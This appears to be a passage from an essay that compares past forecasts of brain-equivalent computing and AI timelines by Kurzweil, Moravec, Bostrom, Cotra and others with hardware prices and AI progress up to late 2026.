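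This takes twenty doublings even from the higher starting point. If they run from 2032 to 2045, each lasts about eight months. In 1999 Kurzweil had assumed steady yearly doubling, which he called "more conservative", and $1,000 would then not match ten billion brains until around 2053. Most of the difference comes from the upward bend, so he trusted it much more in 2005 than in 1999.

In 1999 Kurzweil suspected that the bend in his chart might be temporary. Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit in the same space. Early computers benefited mainly from the extra speed, but in the 1990s designers also learned to use the extra transistors to do several calculations at once, which shortened the doubling time. It should stop getting shorter once designers fully exploit both gains. In a note Kurzweil mentioned the alternative, that the growth rate itself is growing, and expected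 Moravec to argue for it in *Robot*, which had not yet appeared. By 2005 Kurzweil was writing of a "gentle but unmistakable exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth", and used Moravec's chart as further evidence. In the intervening years he had corresponded with Moravec about models of accelerating growth, which may have influenced him, though he had seen the bend in his own chart from the start.

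### Finney's objection

A mailing list member described a talk in which Kurzweil showed an upward-bending chart, and Damien Broderick guessed that the chart was Moravec's. The programmer Hal Finney questioned the bend in his reply, *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, in January 1999, the month Kurzweil's book came out. He drew on Moravec's own observation that the points for the 1990s lie closer together than those for earlier decades. Moravec thought this was because competition was driving weak machines off the market more quickly.

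If so, Finney argued, the chart compares good and bad machines from the earlier decades with only good ones from the 1990s. That would make the trend turn upward at the end even if the best machines were improving no faster than before. He thought that if the missing weak machines were added, the data would fit slow growth until 1940, fast growth until about 1960, and a slightly slower, constant rate since then. He also considered all such extrapolations worthless, because nearly every technology grows exponentially for a while and then reaches a limit.

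Finney's objection applies even more strongly to Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil plotted ten machines from the 1950s and nine from the 1960s, with a wide spread. Two computers from 1960, the IBM 1620 and the PDP-1, differ a hundredfold in computing power per $1,000. He plotted three machines from the 1990s, all Pentium personal computers.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare only the best machines of each period. Kurzweil printed his data in the notes, so this is easy to do. The following table leaves out Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, because it was built for a single job:

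| Period | From | To | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908–1949 | Hollerith tabulator | BINAC | 3.0 years |
| 1949–1965 | BINAC | PDP-8 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1982 | PDP-8 | IBM PC | 2.8 years |
| 1982–1998 | IBM PC | Pentium II | 1.6 years |

Growth sped up in the middle of the century, slowed down for seventeen years and then returned to its earlier pace, so the doubling time did not shrink steadily. Finney was right about the slowdown after the 1960s but did not allow for the recovery. From 1993 to 1998, the doubling time was about a year, as Kurzweil claimed. But these results depend heavily on a few machines. With Colossus included, the bend in the growth curve disappears, and the doubling time is almost the same from 1908 to 1943 as from 1943 to 1998, at a little over two years.

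A single speed-up around 1940 would also explain much of the upward curve, and it would not imply that the doubling time keeps shrinking. This explanation fits AI Impacts' finding that growth before the 1940s was small and ambiguous.

Kurzweil's later figures are a better test, because they cover the years in which the doubling time should have dropped below twelve months. In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he presented a new chart without mentioning Moravec. It runs from 1939 to 2023 and shows only the best price-performance achieved, which removes the selection effect that Finney described. Kurzweil called the result "a roughly straight line" and gave the doubling time as about sixteen months. According to him, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had when *The Singularity Is Near* came out eighteen years earlier. If the amount had doubled every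 year, it would have grown about 260,000-fold.

His figures still allow for a slight acceleration in the growth rate. He also wrote that a dollar bought 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, which implies an average doubling time of about 20 months up to 2005 and 16 months afterwards. But his calculation for 2045 requires a doubling time of about eight months. In 2024 he kept the 2045 date, though he seems to expect a smaller change by that year. He now predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold", whereas in 2005 he predicted a billion times the intelligence of all humanity.

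## How did Bostrom use Moravec's brain estimate, and how have such forecasts fared?

On 23 March 1998 Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, emailed a mailing list to announce the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. His message, *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*, consisted mostly of the abstract of Moravec's article on when computer hardware would match the brain. Bostrom had probably read the article before it appeared. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) cites a 1997 version and starts its calculations from December 1997, the month the journal received Moravec's manuscript.

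In his paper, Bostrom outlined a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. He thanked Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg for their comments, all of whom criticised this kind of forecast at about the same time.

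### A lower and an upper bound

Bostrom first estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom's upper bound for the brain's computing power was 10^17 operations per second. The true figure might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise. For the lower bound, he used Moravec's estimate of 10^14 (100 million MIPS), which Moravec had scaled up from the retina.

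Sandberg had objected that the retina is unusually well optimised. Bostrom thought this made Moravec's figure safer, because an estimate based on the retina should be too high if anything. Finding edges is a simple task that evolution has had time to perfect, so the retina should waste less of its capacity than the cortex does. But this assumes that neurons in the cortex do roughly the same kind of work as neurons in the retina, which Sandberg doubted.

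The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom worked out when its successors would reach each bound, and the sum is easy to redo:

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 (rounded) | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
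| 2.5 × 10^17 (unrounded) | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's later dates match the unrounded figure, so he probably used that one. His date of 2008 is a year later than the calculation gives, but that makes little difference in such a rough forecast.

Bostrom's dates were for the world's best machines, and he cautioned that AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to comparable ones. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, earlier than either of his upper-bound dates.

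Bostrom's most serious reservation concerns Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second. That much computing power is enough to run a brain only if programmers can replace each group of 1,000 neurons with something that takes much less computation. Bostrom pointed out that they might learn how to do this only after simulating a whole working brain neuron by neuron. The first human-level machine would then need close to the upper bound, and Moravec's figure would apply to later, more efficient versions.

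### From hardware to superintelligence

Bostrom cited Moravec again to answer people who thought AI had already failed. He quoted at length Moravec's account of AI programs being stuck for decades on computers of about 1 MIPS. If weak hardware explained the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s, then the cause was about to disappear, and the old failures were poor evidence about AI's future.

That is a fair answer to the sceptics, but it only removes an objection. Bostrom overreached when he wrote that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded at that stage". That would be true only if any human-level program needed close to 10^14 at minimum. The retina comparison doesn't establish a minimum, because it is based on what the vision programs of the time needed, and better programs might need less.

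Moravec expected the software to come from roboticists and their customers improving machines step by step, while Bostrom expected it to come from neuroscience. He imagined an artificial neural network that would learn as a child does, through cameras, microphones and robot limbs, using learning rules copied from the brain. The network would also need suitable initial wiring, which Bostrom argued might be fairly simple because the cortex is adaptable. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough for this by about 2012.

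He then argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, which made Moravec's date for hardware part of a superintelligence forecast. Machines would help design better machines, as I. J. Good had proposed in 1965. Even without better designs, a chip twice as fast would let the same mind think twice as fast, and engineers could copy what one machine had learned into others.

Bostrom checked his forecast in a series of postscripts. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L ran at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, exceeding Moravec's figure within the period Bostrom had forecast, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The lack of a breakthrough doesn't refute either of them, because neither had claimed that a fast enough computer would become intelligent at once, and few AI researchers could have used such a machine.

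The same postscript shows how much the computing target depends on the level of detail simulated. The Swiss Blue Brain project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons, including their ion channels, on a computer running at 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain, but scaling by his own count of 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^20, two million times Moravec's figure.

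In March 2008 Bostrom clarified that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability below 50%.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the best-known attack on the method, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a conversation with the Moravec of 1988, who predicts "strong AI" for about 2010. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. Yudkowsky argues that the power required falls as knowledge grows and will at some point meet the rising power available, but that nobody can say when because nobody can plot how the requirement will fall.

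*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also compares computing power with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy very differently, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation. The comparison shows why two systems that use the same amount of a resource need not have equal ability, but it goes too far. AI programs have repeatedly improved when they had more computation, whereas a bigger power supply doesn't improve a program by itself.

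This objection applies less to Bostrom's paper than to Moravec's. Bostrom's two bounds are, in effect, the computing power needed for a mind at two levels of knowledge, and he separately guessed when that knowledge would arrive, though he admitted the guess was weak.

Several readers replied that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano traced the 2010 date to a hardware passage in *Mind Children* that gives 2010 for an expensive supercomputer and 2030 for a cheap personal computer. He thought Moravec expected large effects from AI somewhere between those dates, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. Lukas Finnveden later added that the imaginary Moravec in Yudkowsky's dialogue is too confident about the effect of errors. In the dialogue,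 two tenfold mistakes shift the date by about seven years, while in the book Moravec allows twenty years for a thousandfold mistake.

Christiano was replying to Yudkowsky's suggestion that Moravec had perhaps updated the argument in 1998, after ten years had made the earlier prediction look less likely. But the 2030 date for a personal computer is already in the 1988 book. Christiano was right about the dates, and this matters for judging Moravec's record. It doesn't answer the main objection, which applies equally to 2030.

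### The cost of training

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned two studies of these questions. In the first, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. He gave most weight to modelling what neurons and synapses do, which suggested that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough.

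Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates from the retina because it is unclear how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also pointed to higher numbers, though Carlsmith considered them weak evidence. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Moravec's figure is a tenth of that central estimate and within the plausible range, and Bostrom's upper bound is at the top of the range.

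Single neurons may still turn out to do far more computing, a possibility that worried Vinge in 1993. Carlsmith described a study in which researchers needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith was wary of relying on a single unpublished result, and gave a less than 10% chance that a brain's abilities require more than 10^21 operations per second.

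The review also noted that Moravec's calculation leaves out the computation needed for training. In machine learning, programmers train a program by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting it, rather than writing the finished version themselves. One image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

The second study, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), based its forecast on the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world. Cotra assumed that such a system would run on about 10^16 operations per second, ten times the central estimate for a brain, because human designs might be less efficient. From this, Cotra estimated how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the system would have and how much experience it would need to set them.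 The result depended heavily on how long the system must act before it gets useful feedback, which could be a second or several years. The median estimates for training ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

A computer with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would take about three billion years to perform 10^31 operations. So the machine he described might be able to run a human-level mind, but its owner could not use it to train one this way. The owner would have to get a mind that someone else had already trained on vastly larger machines.

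This is roughly how AI works now. A system that uses a trillion parameters for every word and produces ten words a second needs about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, well below Moravec's figure. The research group Epoch AI reported in 2025 that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Training takes far more computation. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the total for GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, at about 10^23 operations. Moravec's machine would need about thirty years to perform that many. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training runs for leading language models have since grown about 10,000-fold, so the same machine would need roughly 300,000 years to complete a current one.

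### The hardware dates

One can estimate the price of Moravec's machine in late 2026 from Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI puts the chip's peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, almost ten times Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). If an H100 costs $20,000 to $40,000, then 10^14 operations per second cost about $2,000 to $4,000. Epoch AI also reports that performance per dollar has roughly doubled since mid-2024 as newer chips took over, which lowers the price to about $1,000 to $2,000.

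The table compares the main forecasts with these prices and those in Carlsmith's review, where a chip performing about 10^14 operations per second cost around $10,000 in 2020.

| Forecast, in operations per second | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*: 10^13 for $10 million | before 2010 | probably by 2005 |
| *Mind Children*: 10^13 for $1,000 | by 2030 | about 2020 |
| Moravec (1998): 10^14 on a supercomputer | about 2008 | by 2005 |
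| Bostrom: 10^17 on a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | by 2020 |
| Moravec (1998): 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | $1,000 to $2,000 in late 2026 |
| Kurzweil (1999): 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | about 2020 | $200,000 to $400,000 in late 2026 |

The first outcome is extrapolated from a supercomputer that the US government ordered for 2000, which was to run at 10^13 operations per second and cost $85 million. Performance per dollar would have to double about three times to bring that cost down to $10 million. The machine in the fourth row is Japan's Fugaku, which reached about 4 × 10^17 operations per second.

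Moravec's dates for hardware have held up very well. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as it does now, $1,000 should buy 10^14 operations per second by about 2028 at the latest. Kurzweil started from a higher brain estimate and assumed that prices would keep halving every year, and his date was wrong by a wide margin.

These prices are somewhat favorable to Moravec because they cover only the chip and count the simple, low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do in bulk. An ordinary processor is far slower. Counting low-precision arithmetic seems acceptable for work like the retina's, which repeats the same small calculation across an image.

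Cheap hardware has almost matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but no $1,000 computer has anything close to the 100 million megabytes of memory he estimated for the brain. Bostrom ignored memory because he, like Moravec, expected computers to keep a ratio of about one byte of memory to each operation per second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, or one byte for every 12,000 operations per second.

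### Whether ability followed hardware

Moravec's claim that AI improves as its computers do looked doubtful in 2005 but looks much more plausible now. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the models have become far more capable. In 2020, Alexander found Cotra's emphasis on computation unintuitive, but he later concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that it had been right and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared.

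But little of this growth came from the trend Moravec plotted, the falling price of computing. Since 2023, the computing power that a fixed sum spent on AI chips can buy has grown about 1.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is only a quarter of a fivefold increase, and most of the rest came from higher spending. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, for instance, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 15 million brains by Moravec's estimate. Moravec's forecasts assumed a fixed budget, although he had blamed shrinking budgets for the field's earlier stagnation.

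Better algorithms mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that hardware deserved the most attention because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that more computing power could make a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

Christiano's evidence from chess supports both of them. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won on far less than a thousandth of that budget. Yet no realistic amount of hardware would make the old software play as well as modern software. So hardware explains most of the progress towards a level that old methods could already reach, and new methods are necessary to go beyond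 it.

### The date for human-level machines

It is too early to judge Moravec's forecast that robots would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Bostrom's forecast also has until 2033 to come true, but he was wrong about how the software would be developed. Neuroscientists did not supply the brain's learning rules by 2012, and today's systems learn by backpropagation, which Bostrom considered unsuitable for large networks because training time grew so quickly with their size. But he was right that machines would acquire most of their abilities by learning.

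Cotra forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors*. That now looks too slow. The main error, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, was underestimating how quickly training algorithms would become more efficient. Cotra expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled every year. Tom Davidson later extended the model to include AI's help with AI research. When John Crox put recent figures into that version in 2025, the forecast date moved to 2030.

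The abilities of current systems make such a date believable. In 2026 Alexander wrote that AI could do most tasks that take a person seconds, was progressing through tasks that take hours, and was about to reach tasks that take a full day. By December the best systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If Crox's date is right, Moravec's date of 2050 was about twenty years too late for intellectual work, even though he was almost exactly right about the price of the hardware. 2050 could still be right for robots, which also have to see, move and handle objects as well as people do.
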